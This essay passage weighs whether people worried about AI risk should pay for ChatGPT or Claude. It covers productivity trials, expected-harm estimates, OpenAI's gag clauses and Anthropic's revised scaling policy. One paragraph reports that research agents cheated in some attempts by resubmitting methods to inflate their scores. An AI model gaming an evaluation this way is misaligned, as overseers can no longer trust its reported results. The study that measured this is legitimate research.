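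A PauseAI member who uses ChatGPT breaks no rule that the group wants to impose on others. Paying is harder to defend, because the member is helping to fund a company while asking governments to stop its main project. The best answer is probably that the member wants a law that binds everyone. People who campaign for higher taxes don't usually send the treasury extra money, and few of us think this discredits them. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it takes longer to explain than the charge does.

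Critics of AI also face this charge over things unrelated to AI. In an essay published by the National Education Policy Center, the writer describes praising activists in Tucson, during a panel, for their work against a data centre in the desert. A co-panelist who favoured AI replied that we shouldn't be eating beef or flying to conventions either. The writer agreed that individual responsibility won't solve the climate crisis, but pointed out that the praise had been for activism, not individual choices. The essay also compares AI with plastic, which Americans can now avoid only at great expense. If AI becomes as hard to avoid, critics will have a better excuse for using it.

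Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, has directed some of her sharpest criticism at people who work for AI companies. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced he was leaving a grantmaking organisation to join Anthropic, she responded with one word, "Sellout". She may view customers differently, since a $240-a-year subscription contributes less to a company than a career there. Her opinion can't be inferred from PauseAI's rule either, because PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate groups. The LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* discusses their split. But anyone who publicly judges other people's ties to AI companies has more to lose by subscribing than someone who only campaigns for a treaty.

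### The example a user sets

Using a model can also influence other people. In March 2023, GPT-4 gave Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software for reading and learning, many ideas for new tools. In his working notes, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (Matuschak, 2023), he asked whether designing with the models, or even talking publicly about their potential, made the danger so much worse that he had a duty to stop. He wanted advanced AI, but developed more slowly or more carefully. He thought that giving up these models entirely might more or less end his career, because they would soon be everywhere.

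His finished essay, *Ethics of AI-based invention* (Matuschak, 2023), begins with an acquaintance giving him the usual reassurance, that he was "just not that important" and nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect. But his influence on other people could do more harm than anything he built, because young designers look up to him, start-ups copy his work, and copycats attract investors who don't share his scruples.

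He also asked what would happen if everybody followed his rule and felt free to invent AI tools as long as the field seemed low-risk and the idea seemed very beneficial. He expected this to displace jobs at an unprecedented rate. The opposite rule, never to invent anything that displaces jobs, would have ruled out the steam engine. A sensible rule would have to consider how fast people lose jobs, how easily they can retrain and what support they get, and he found that impossible to evaluate in most cases. A subscriber who asks "what if everyone paid?" has the same difficulty, because the answer depends on what the companies would do with the money and what governments would do about the companies.

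Matuschak decided not to abstain completely. He committed to publishing AI-based tools only if he thought they were likely to bring significant social benefit, to avoiding projects that would directly displace jobs or could become weapons, and to not gushing about new models on social media. These commitments concern what he makes and promotes, so they apply only partly to someone who just buys a subscription. But they suggest that enthusiastic posts about a new model, read by thousands, could matter more than the $20 subscription fee.

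One LessWrong user went further and resolved to tell nobody about using AI, except people who would vote to shut down the whole field. This avoids advertising the product, but it would be risky for a public campaigner, because a secret subscription would look much worse than an open one if it came out.

Matuschak relied partly on how the decision felt. He asked himself whether he was trying to "get away with" something. A month earlier, the thought of any AI project had left him feeling contorted. After making his commitments he felt calmer, though he still noticed a hint of motivated reasoning. He judged that his reading tool was acceptable for now, but resolved to give up AI work altogether if he came to believe it was corroding him morally.

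## Weighing what a subscriber gains as models become research tools

Ladish thought OpenAI was behaving recklessly, but he did not advise other worried people to stop paying for its models, even if they didn't donate to offset their payments. After using ChatGPT and Claude for a few months, he valued them for research and for understanding AI systems. He also thought it would be "quite bad for the world" if conscientious people avoided them, because they would be at a disadvantage in fields such as AI policy and alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend.

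His three arguments, about productivity, familiarity and influence, can fail separately. A model may be no good at a particular person's job. Someone may be able to learn what the models can do without paying every month. And worried people lose influence by abstaining only if the models give everyone else a real advantage.

### Productivity, familiarity and influence

Early reports of productivity gains were modest. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Ladish's post, a programmer wrote that ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot could produce a starter program without him having to read much of the manuals. The program broke in places, but fixing it was quicker than starting from nothing. Even small savings can justify the price to the buyer. Another commenter, peterhartree, assumed that Ladish's time was worth $500 an hour. At that rate, a $20 subscription pays for itself if it saves two and a half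 minutes a month.

Paying can also correct a false impression of what AI can do, which is important for people who campaign about AI or advise governments on it. In December 2023, Willison (2023) reported that when Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, polled his audiences, almost everyone said they had used the free version of ChatGPT, but hardly anyone had used GPT-4. Mollick increasingly thought that by giving away the weaker model, OpenAI was causing people to miss why AI seemed so important to users of the stronger one.

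But becoming familiar with the models costs less than using them to be more productive, because a person can gain much of that familiarity in a month. One reply to *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?* advised setting a deadline for giving up the subscription, and its writer was paying for only one month. What a person learns in a month goes out of date as new models appear, so they might need to subscribe for a month once or twice a year, which would cost $20 to $40 instead of $240 for the full year.

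The argument about influence came up again in late 2023, when someone asked on LessWrong how to use AI without adding to the risk. The asker barely used AI tools, out of revulsion at the harms they might cause, but expected that people who didn't adopt them would become far less productive. The asker reasoned that if people who worry about AI hold back while others carry on, power will shift away from those who care about safety.

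A commenter on *Why not just boycott LLMs?* predicted that boycotters would become "irrelevant Luddites" and then die out culturally, like people who left social media for good reasons and were no longer there to argue for them. The post had already conceded that using the models might soon become unavoidable for anyone competing with AI enthusiasts, but argued that in early 2023 it wasn't yet. PhD applicants that year, for example, weren't yet competing only with people who had used a model to improve their research proposals. The post suggested that some of the enthusiasm for every new tool was motivated reasoning, and argued that people should at least try to delay model use becoming the norm.

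That was a sensible reply when the models saved a programmer some time with the manual, and it gets weaker as they improve.

The influence argument also resembles one that AI companies have used to justify building frontier models, which is that if careful people don't do it, careless people will. Anyone who rejects this argument when Anthropic makes it has to explain why they accept it from Anthropic's customers. The best explanation is probably that one customer contributes many millions of times less to the harm than the company does. But then the customer has to compare that harm with the benefit, and can't assume that it is good for worried people to take part.

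### Comparing the user's loss with everyone else's

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on McCluskey's *Boycott OpenAI*, claimed that boycotting an AI company generally hurts an individual LessWrong user more than it hurts the company's revenue or reputation. He advised people to "use the most powerful AI tools", adding that he believed this strongly but wasn't justifying it there. When somebody said that the free version of ChatGPT was now good enough, a commenter, apparently Stein-Perlman, agreed that OpenAI's latest model wasn't obviously the best chatbot. He objected to boycotting without weighing the costs and benefits.

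His claim is plausible, but people like McCluskey are worried about what the company might do to everyone else, not about harm to the company. A user's lost productivity matters on that scale only if the user's work does, and Stein-Perlman was writing for a forum where many people work on AI risk.

In *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, Alexei, who found the appeal to productivity laughable, compared using the technology to destroying a commons, with no easy way to make reparation. This is a good argument against using a chatbot for ordinary office work, since finishing a report early hardly makes up for a higher risk of extinction. It is weaker against a researcher who uses the saved time to reduce that risk.

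TheoC made a roughly similar distinction, telling Ladish that paying for ChatGPT Plus was likely to be very harmful in expectation unless the subscriber used it directly for alignment work. Neel Nanda thought "very harmful" was unreasonably strong. He accepted in principle that a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large, but he thought Ladish's day job reducing AI risk had a vastly greater effect than ChatGPT's total effect divided by several million users. If AI is more dangerous than we think, both effects grow, so their ratio stays the same.

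The rough estimate from earlier was that a year of ChatGPT Plus raises the chance of extinction by a little over one in ten billion. Suppose that a thousand safety researchers together lower the chance by one percentage point in a year, the same amount that OpenAI's revenue is assumed to raise it in that estimate. Each researcher then lowers it by one in 100,000. The subscription would break even if it made a researcher about 0.001% more productive, which is a minute and a half of extra work in a 2,000-hour year. If the researchers are a hundred times less effective than that, the subscription has to save about two and a half hours.

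These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result for a researcher whose work helps at all. Research that accidentally speeds up dangerous AI would reverse it. The gain also depends on the best alternative to subscribing, which for many people is using a free model rather than working without AI.

Some people distrust this kind of calculation even when the result is clear. In a May 2024 thread on the EA Forum, a commenter wrote that ChatGPT greatly increased their team's productivity, and doubted that effective altruists should give it up. Someone replied that an animal welfare activist could equally say that eating factory-farmed meat in random restaurants saves time for helping animals. They said the naive maths might work, but a broader conception of ethics would discourage it. The comparison is persuasive partly because eating meat saves an activist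 so little time. If it doubled what the activist could do for animals, refusing it would be much harder.

### From a disputed tool to one people won't give up

In May 2024 people still disagreed about whether the models were useful at all. In another thread about paying OpenAI, a commenter said the models were no use to them for work or personal interests. The commenter wrote that the models were usually right about things that were easy to look up and almost always wrong about things that weren't, so they would only help people who were bad at searching, bad at writing, or didn't need correct answers, such as students with an essay to hand in.

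Another commenter called this blatantly wrong. The day before, they had shown GPT-4o a picture of some mathematics and asked why one formula was the solution to another, and it had written out the derivation. The sceptic replied that they hadn't tried the models on maths, but that on non-obvious questions about chemistry, biology, engineering or the wording of patents, the models were wrong more than 90% of the time. The sceptic asked to see the derivation, but the sharing function was broken.

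Both could have been right about their own work, but neither had measured anything, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

METR, a research institute that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial between February and June 2025 to test how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR's later summary (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. On average, the programmers overestimated how much AI helped them by about 40 percentage points.

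At that time, a worried programmer of this kind could probably have given up AI at work without losing anything. The result also casts doubt on every subscriber's report of being a few per cent more productive, because an error of 40 points could easily make a loss look like a gain.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

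METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One participant said that working the old way felt like walking across the city when you're used to taking an Uber. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off.

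Their reluctance matters to anyone who plans to subscribe now and cancel if the company behaves badly, because cancelling will be harder after a year of relying on the tool.

Working faster also doesn't always mean doing more valuable work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, even though the project hardly needed one. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is about $2,400 for someone earning $100,000 a year.

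The survey is weak evidence for the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and other respondents came from its staff's networks. Seven respondents gave answers to two or more questions that put the increase in the value of their work from AI at tenfold or higher. METR could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They are also the surveyed group most like the people in this debate, since METR largely studies whether AI could become dangerous. METR's favoured explanation is that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged themselves in 2025. If so, other people's estimates should be adjusted down by a lot. But even a 1% gain, far below any of the survey's medians, would be hundreds of times what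 a safety researcher needs to break even on the calculation above.

### Agents that do safety research

By 2026 some models could do parts of safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents' task was to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training).

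Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on several tests. The agents could read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

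Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The contest's setup favoured the agents. The human researchers couldn't see a score and try again, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so luck probably helped. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for promising methods, which people then refine. However, 30 further runs in which the agents started from a human idea did no better than runs in which they chose their own direction.

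An agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips for training. A safety researcher who refuses to pay for frontier models gives up this way of working, which is a much bigger sacrifice than the few per cent that people were arguing about in 2023. But the possible harm has grown too, because the company receives as much for two days' work as a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays in four years.

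The method only works on problems that a test can score. It may not help with open-ended questions, such as how to uncover information a model has but doesn't reveal. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so the company that sells the model has an interest in the result. The researchers have published their code, so others can check it.

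Agents like these may help the people building more powerful AI more than they help safety research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, the spread of these tools may be bad overall, even though each safety researcher gains by using them. That would be a reason to want limits that apply to everyone, but a poor reason for safety researchers to abstain alone, since the people building the models would keep using the agents.

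### Who pays now

People's habits seem to have changed along with the models. In 2023, people tried a subscription for a month or justified it at length. *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?* asked whether paying was indefensible, and Ladish paired his subscription with donations.

In May 2024, one EA Forum commenter was paying OpenAI and Anthropic $20 a month each and considering which subscription to drop. Others were cancelling ChatGPT that month or had never paid for any model.

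During 2025, METR saw more open-source programmers take up coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Half of the respondents to its 2026 survey regularly used Claude Code. Social scientists have been slower to adopt these agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, of 1,260 surveyed in February and March of that year, 81% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

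Many chatbot users don't pay for their own access. *Close Encounters of the AI Kind*, Imagining the Digital Future's January 2025 survey of American chatbot users, found that 20% had a paid subscription and that someone else paid for most of those subscriptions. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 Americans with a background in software and found that 91% had used a language model for work.

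Nobody seems to have published a survey of which models AI safety researchers use and who pays for them. One can reasonably infer that most of these researchers have gone from hesitantly paying for models themselves to using them routinely, but the only evidence is scattered forum remarks and surveys of other professions.

An individual's objections have less effect when an employer pays. A researcher who objects can refuse to use a tool that colleagues use, or try to persuade their institute to stop buying it. Persuading the institute would matter more, because an institute that runs agents through the API can spend far more than any of its staff would on a personal subscription.

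### Work, donations and entertainment

The argument that models are useful enough to pay for is strongest for technical safety researchers, because their work bears directly on the risk and involves a lot of programming and experiments. It also applies to people who work on AI policy or campaign about AI, but the trials measured programmers, so they provide little evidence about how much faster a model makes someone who drafts legislation or organises protests. A better reason for these people to pay is to become familiar with the models, which may require only an occasional month's subscription.

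The argument can work for a person with an unrelated job if they donate the extra income to the cause. The 2023 EA Forum post that weighed a boycott suggested that people who earned more with AI's help could donate far more than their subscription cost. That is possible, but an accountant who uses ChatGPT to save an hour a week and spends it gardening benefits personally without reducing the risk from AI.

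Someone who pays for a chatbot purely as entertainment can't appeal to usefulness in this sense. They can still say that the harm from one subscription is negligible, or that they enjoy it enough to accept the harm, as people do with holiday flights. In one of the May 2024 threads, a commenter who had worked on climate change, and had tried to give up fossil fuels completely before moderating that position, suggested a similar compromise for AI, perhaps using GPT only for work. With a flat monthly price, extra use brings the company no extra subscription money, so a researcher who already subscribes for work gains little by not also using it for fun.

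## Choosing between companies: switching to Claude or paying none of them

Someone who decides to keep paying for a model still has to choose a company. In the early threads, that company was usually OpenAI. In May 2024, OpenAI gave its worried customers several reasons to leave.

In 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing capacity. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety research there had become harder and harder, like "sailing against the wind". The public also learned that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' equity in the company unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI then withdrew those agreements.

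Robert Cousineau wrote on LessWrong that he had stopped paying for ChatGPT that week. He had told himself that $20 a month was probably fine because smarter people with views like his, who knew far more about OpenAI than he did, thought it was "not a horrible place". Then some of those people left, and he took their departure as the best warning they knew how to give.

Another LessWrong user, niplav, cancelled at about the same time and gave three reasons: OpenAI had closed the superalignment team, niplav probably wouldn't use ChatGPT much any more, and Claude had just become available in Europe. Only one of these is about OpenAI's conduct. Many people probably cancel for a mix of reasons like this, so it is hard to say how many cancellations a scandal caused.

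On the EA Forum, adekcz took the firmest position, writing that paying for GPT while worrying about AI had been "debatable" until the previous week but was now "unjustifiable". adekcz offered a cynical reading of the history, in which the superalignment team had existed only while safety-minded people held some power at OpenAI, and disappeared once Sam Altman had won the struggle over the board. adekcz also urged readers to stop using the free version.

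If paying OpenAI is harmful because it speeds up dangerous AI, it was already harmful in April 2024. Closing a safety team made each dollar paid to OpenAI somewhat more harmful, and it took away customers' excuse that part of their money went to a serious effort to control the technology. The closure is a better reason to switch companies than to suddenly refuse to pay any of them. One commenter, apparently adekcz, said they had subscribed to Claude and trusted Anthropic much more, but were ready to abandon it too if it fell short on safety.

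### McCluskey's ranking

A month later McCluskey published *Boycott OpenAI*. He objected to the threats against departing employees' equity and to what he called Altman's pattern of lying about important topics. He said he held AI companies to a higher standard than ordinary companies because they may gain unusual power.

McCluskey was targeting OpenAI's recruitment, not its revenue. He thought that if a few good researchers chose to work elsewhere, OpenAI might be a distant third in five years instead of the leader. He wanted researchers to stay away unless OpenAI clearly reformed, for example by firing Altman. He also argued that staying away was in their own interest, because the value of OpenAI's unusual equity depends on the company treating holders fairly, and OpenAI had just shown that it might not.

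OpenAI's recruiting is a more promising target than its revenue, because one good researcher contributes far more to a company than one subscriber does. But any effect on recruiting would come from the post, and hardly at all from the cancellation. A researcher with an offer from OpenAI might well worry about the equity, but is unlikely to care whether the person raising it pays for ChatGPT. Researchers who turn OpenAI down also mostly stay in the field, and Leike himself went to Anthropic.

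McCluskey was unsure whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, deserved a boycott, partly because he wasn't sure it was a serious company. Google had "shown some signs of being evil", but its AI laboratory, DeepMind, seemed relatively ethical to him, and he encouraged good researchers to work there. Anthropic seemed to him a good deal more ethical than OpenAI. He was comfortable paying for Claude, but said his evidence was too weak to say more.

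Some of the evidence was very thin. He had heard the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey praise the character of Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* searched for five minutes and found only an interview in which de Grey said he and Hassabis knew each other and kept in touch.

A customer who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in June 2024 over OpenAI's gag clauses had moved to another company that used them. In July, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made public that Anthropic had also used severance agreements that barred people from criticising the company or mentioning this condition. According to a 2025 EA Forum post attacking Anthropic, the company dealt with the problem only then, two months after the same practice had disgraced OpenAI. The post doesn't accuse Anthropic of threatening anybody's equity, which was the worst part of OpenAI's conduct.

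### Whether Claude can replace ChatGPT

People who switch to Claude rarely spell out their argument, but it seems to depend on three premises: that Claude is a close enough substitute for ChatGPT, that Anthropic is less likely than OpenAI to cause a catastrophe, and that Anthropic grows by taking customers from its rivals instead of making the whole industry bigger. If all three are true, a customer can switch, keep a useful tool and make the world slightly safer.

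By mid-2024 many users found the products interchangeable. One commenter on McCluskey's post had decided to switch once the gap between OpenAI's best model and the best one from "a more ethical company" was small enough. The commenter switched when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored about as well as OpenAI's model on most benchmarks. Two days after McCluskey's post, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which another commenter said beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on most benchmarks. *OpenAI Boycott Revisit* called switching easy and Sonnet the better model. Bregman, in a message Laing passed on, said that switching takes ten seconds and that the cost is "essentially zero".

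That is true of opening an account, but less true for someone who relies on features that only one company offers. In 2024 one user stayed with ChatGPT Plus for its code interpreter, PDF uploads, image generator and custom versions of the chatbot. An EA Forum commenter who paid both companies expected to miss some of the same features after dropping to OpenAI's free tier. A product can also get worse after a customer switches to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported in April that Claude users were complaining about its performance.

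The companies seem to think that customers will switch. In June 2026 Anthropic paused a plan to stop some heavy uses, such as third-party apps, from drawing on the ordinary subscription allowance, just before it was due to take effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) described the pause as coming amid growing price competition. In October, Anthropic gave subscribers on its more expensive plans API credits worth as much as their monthly fee, and OpenAI launched a nearly identical offer within weeks. Willison (2026) welcomed this because he subscribes to both.

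People like him pay for Claude in addition to ChatGPT. If someone tries Claude on principle, likes it, and keeps ChatGPT for the things Claude does worse, they have doubled their payments to frontier companies.

So for most users the products are close substitutes. They became close only because Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, which is one of the main complaints that people worried about AI risk have against Anthropic.

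### Whether Anthropic's gain is its rivals' loss

Cancelling ChatGPT takes $20 a month away from OpenAI whether the customer switches to Claude or keeps the money. The case for switching rather than paying neither company therefore depends on what Anthropic does with the extra revenue.

A LessWrong commenter's median guess was that a dollar spent by Anthropic does 75% as much harm as a dollar spent by an average frontier company. If OpenAI is average, moving a subscription from ChatGPT to Claude removes a quarter of the harm, while cancelling it removes all of it. For paying Anthropic to be as good as paying nobody, each dollar it received would have to take 75 cents from its rivals, on top of the dollar the customer had stopped paying OpenAI.

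Paying for Claude instead of ChatGPT might take some resources away from OpenAI. Advanced chips are scarce, and a chip that Anthropic buys this year is one that OpenAI can't have. The same goes for experienced researchers. But chip makers respond to demand by building more factories, and investors who see one AI company do well tend to put money into the others.

The industry's history suggests that a successful company brings in competitors. Another critical post on the EA Forum in 2025 draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao to describe what happened after OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. Google's leaders had been reluctant to pool their computing power for one giant model, but after ChatGPT they declared a "code red" and merged their two AI laboratories, which went on to produce Gemini. OpenAI's early customers therefore helped persuade Google to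 spend more on its own AI work. Hao was also told that Chinese companies and investors began funding enormous models only once they had seen that customers would pay.

Recent figures support this. Many people moved from ChatGPT to Claude in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, yet OpenAI's annualised revenue still roughly tripled between 2025 and September 2026, if the press report mentioned earlier is right. This shows that both companies can grow quickly at the same time, though OpenAI might have grown even faster without a strong competitor. When they compete by giving subscribers more for the same price, as they did in October 2026, they need more computing capacity to serve the same customers.

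Dickens tentatively reached a similar conclusion. He listed as a limitation of his model that Anthropic may be the least unsafe AI company, in which case speeding it up improves our chances, but said in a footnote that he expected speeding it up to be bad, though he was "not confident about that". An earlier draft suggested that paying might do good if the company spent part of the money on alignment research. He dropped the idea because the money would also speed up AI, and because he saw no strong reason to expect higher revenue to raise total spending on alignment.

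Much of the disagreement depends on whether it matters more who builds the first superhuman AI or when it is built. McCluskey wanted OpenAI to fall from first place to third, and a customer who switches to Claude helps in two ways, by weakening OpenAI and strengthening Anthropic. Dickens worries about when it will be built. If timing matters more, a dollar to Anthropic does nearly as much damage as a dollar to OpenAI, and perhaps more, because a close race gives both companies a reason to hurry.

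The commenter who gave the numbers believed that Anthropic makes things worse on balance by adding competition, but also that a superintelligence under Anthropic's control is a bit less likely to kill everyone than one under anybody else's. The 75 combines these two views. It supports switching from ChatGPT to Claude, but gives someone who wasn't paying for any model no reason to start paying for Claude.

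A customer can also switch to a company other than Anthropic. One LessWrong user was paying for Gemini in May 2024. Felix's *Is any AI safe from your boycott?* reports a poll on a student newspaper's Instagram account in which two-thirds of the people who had left ChatGPT went to Claude and 19% went to Google. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a $20 Gemini subscription may add less to its AI spending than the same $20 would at a company that depends on AI revenue. Nobody in these threads seems to have explored this possibility.

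### Why Anthropic says it builds these models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, giving safety as their reason. Anthropic argued early on that many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. On this view, a company has to have frontier models to study them. Anthropic also acknowledged the risk that safety research might speed up the technology it was meant to make safe.

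Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that someone will build the technology anyway. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he calls progress in AI inexorable but thinks people can change the order in which advances arrive and how companies release them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." A subscriber who accepts this can see the $20 as helping a better company steer the technology.

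The 2025 post that draws on Hao's book replies that the founders themselves helped to speed up AI development. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he insisted on training GPT-3 with all ten thousand of the chips Microsoft was about to supply, when people considered a few dozen a lot. Several future founders of Anthropic also published the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. According to the post, this showed competitors which approach to pursue. The post calls the founders "moderate accelerationists" and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

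The history undermines the claim that progress was inevitable, since according to Hao no other company was willing to spend on that scale until OpenAI had done so. But it mostly covers events before Anthropic existed, and its author says plainly that it isn't a balanced analysis. A subscriber today isn't paying for GPT-3, so the history matters to them as evidence of how Anthropic's leaders decide when safety and speed conflict, and Anthropic now has its own record on that.

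The post about gag clauses examines that record and concludes that people should treat Anthropic as a normal company racing to build more capable AI. The central charge concerns a promise that Anthropic may or may not have made. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern recalled getting the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, to avoid pushing others to go faster. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said went beyond anything others had released. Some employees later said that not pushing the frontier had been a rough priority for a time but never a commitment.

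Because of this same model, people on LessWrong came to believe they could leave OpenAI without losing much. If Anthropic had held back as Moskovitz and Gwern expected, Claude would have stayed a little worse than ChatGPT, and switching would have been a sacrifice. Customers who want a company that holds back will probably have to accept a worse product.

The post also doubts that anyone inside Anthropic could stop the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but the author thinks those directors may be unable to dismiss the chief executive. This is speculation, because the investors' agreement isn't public and the author hasn't seen it. Still, customers can't check whether the trust would work, so it isn't a good reason to pay Anthropic.

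Another LessWrong commenter thinks Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI, because it attracts people who care about the risk and gives them a financial reason to keep quiet. The commenter who gave the figure of 75 also thought there was a significant chance, though below half, that Anthropic has the worst effects of any company, because its concern for safety reassures people and so prevents good regulation. Suppose the chance is 30%, and that if so, a dollar to Anthropic does 150 units of harm instead of 75. Then the expected harm is about 98 units, which removes almost all of Anthropic's advantage over an average company.

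### The pledge to pause

From 2023, defenders of Anthropic could point to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a written commitment that sorted models into safety levels and set out the precautions each level required. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to take those precautions. However, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a competitor had reached a dangerous level, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how great the danger was and press the US government to act.

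In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that drops this commitment. Under the new text, as quoted by PJ Media (2026), a conservative opinion site, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". So the company will hold back only while it judges itself to be well ahead. Competitors match each other's offers within weeks, so that condition may rarely be met.

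*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi, gives the fullest account of the argument that followed. Zvi thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and now offers only "statements of intent". He credits the company for announcing the change in advance, which he considers much better than quietly ignoring the old policy once it became inconvenient.

Anthropic's defenders gave several replies. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks binding commitments are a mistake when nobody yet knows enough to choose them well. Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how much governments and rivals would do by now, and that the new version still has some force because it lets outsiders verify more about the risks. The researcher known as davidad thought that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as a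 first step towards an international agreement but no longer did, and that racing was now the best option for most people alive.

Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he said Anthropic should never have published it, and that people who break promises should answer for it. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained online that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, had replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. In 2026, Hubinger said in his defence that he had only meant that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, and hadn't promised that they would never move.

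Someone who chose Claude because Anthropic had promised to stop if things got too dangerous has lost that reason, even if Karnofsky is right about commitments. He may well be, since pausing alone might achieve little if less careful companies carried on. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, noted that this was the second time such a reassurance had failed. In 2022 Anthropic employees had told him that the company wouldn't push the frontier, and when that reassurance failed, the policy replaced it.

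Zvi credits the policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, and with shaping California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which put the idea into law. This is the best evidence that a careful company at the frontier can improve the others. By the same reasoning, its retreat can make them worse, and Zvi expects the retreat to weaken everyone's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

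Some critics never valued the policy. Heidy Khlaaf, whose comments appear in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, and that it is now dropping a "veneer of safety". A customer who shares her priorities had little reason to prefer Claude before February either.

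Zvi suggests giving more weight to a stand a company takes now than to a promise to take one later. He gives Anthropic credit for resisting the Pentagon, even if it chose the wrong issue. This advice suits subscribers, who pay by the month and can cancel if the company's conduct changes. But they would have to keep track of that conduct, and people who depend on a tool may find it hard to drop, for the reason given in the previous section.

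### What insiders know, and who cancels Claude

Cousineau had relied on people inside OpenAI who shared his worries. Judged the same way, Anthropic looked less reassuring in September 2026 than it would have two years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, was leaving Anthropic because both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

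One resignation is much less than the break-up of a whole team, and many safety researchers remain at Anthropic. But some of their statements aren't very reassuring. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's response to Coxon, which put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

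This means that the favoured company expects to build something it doesn't yet know how to control, though an outsider could also read it as unusual honesty. Its senior staff are also an unreliable source on whether customers should pay it. Habryka pointed out that the people who had defended the old policy were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Someone who gives up a job like that to criticise the company is more credible than someone who keeps it and defends the company, though Coxon could still be wrong.

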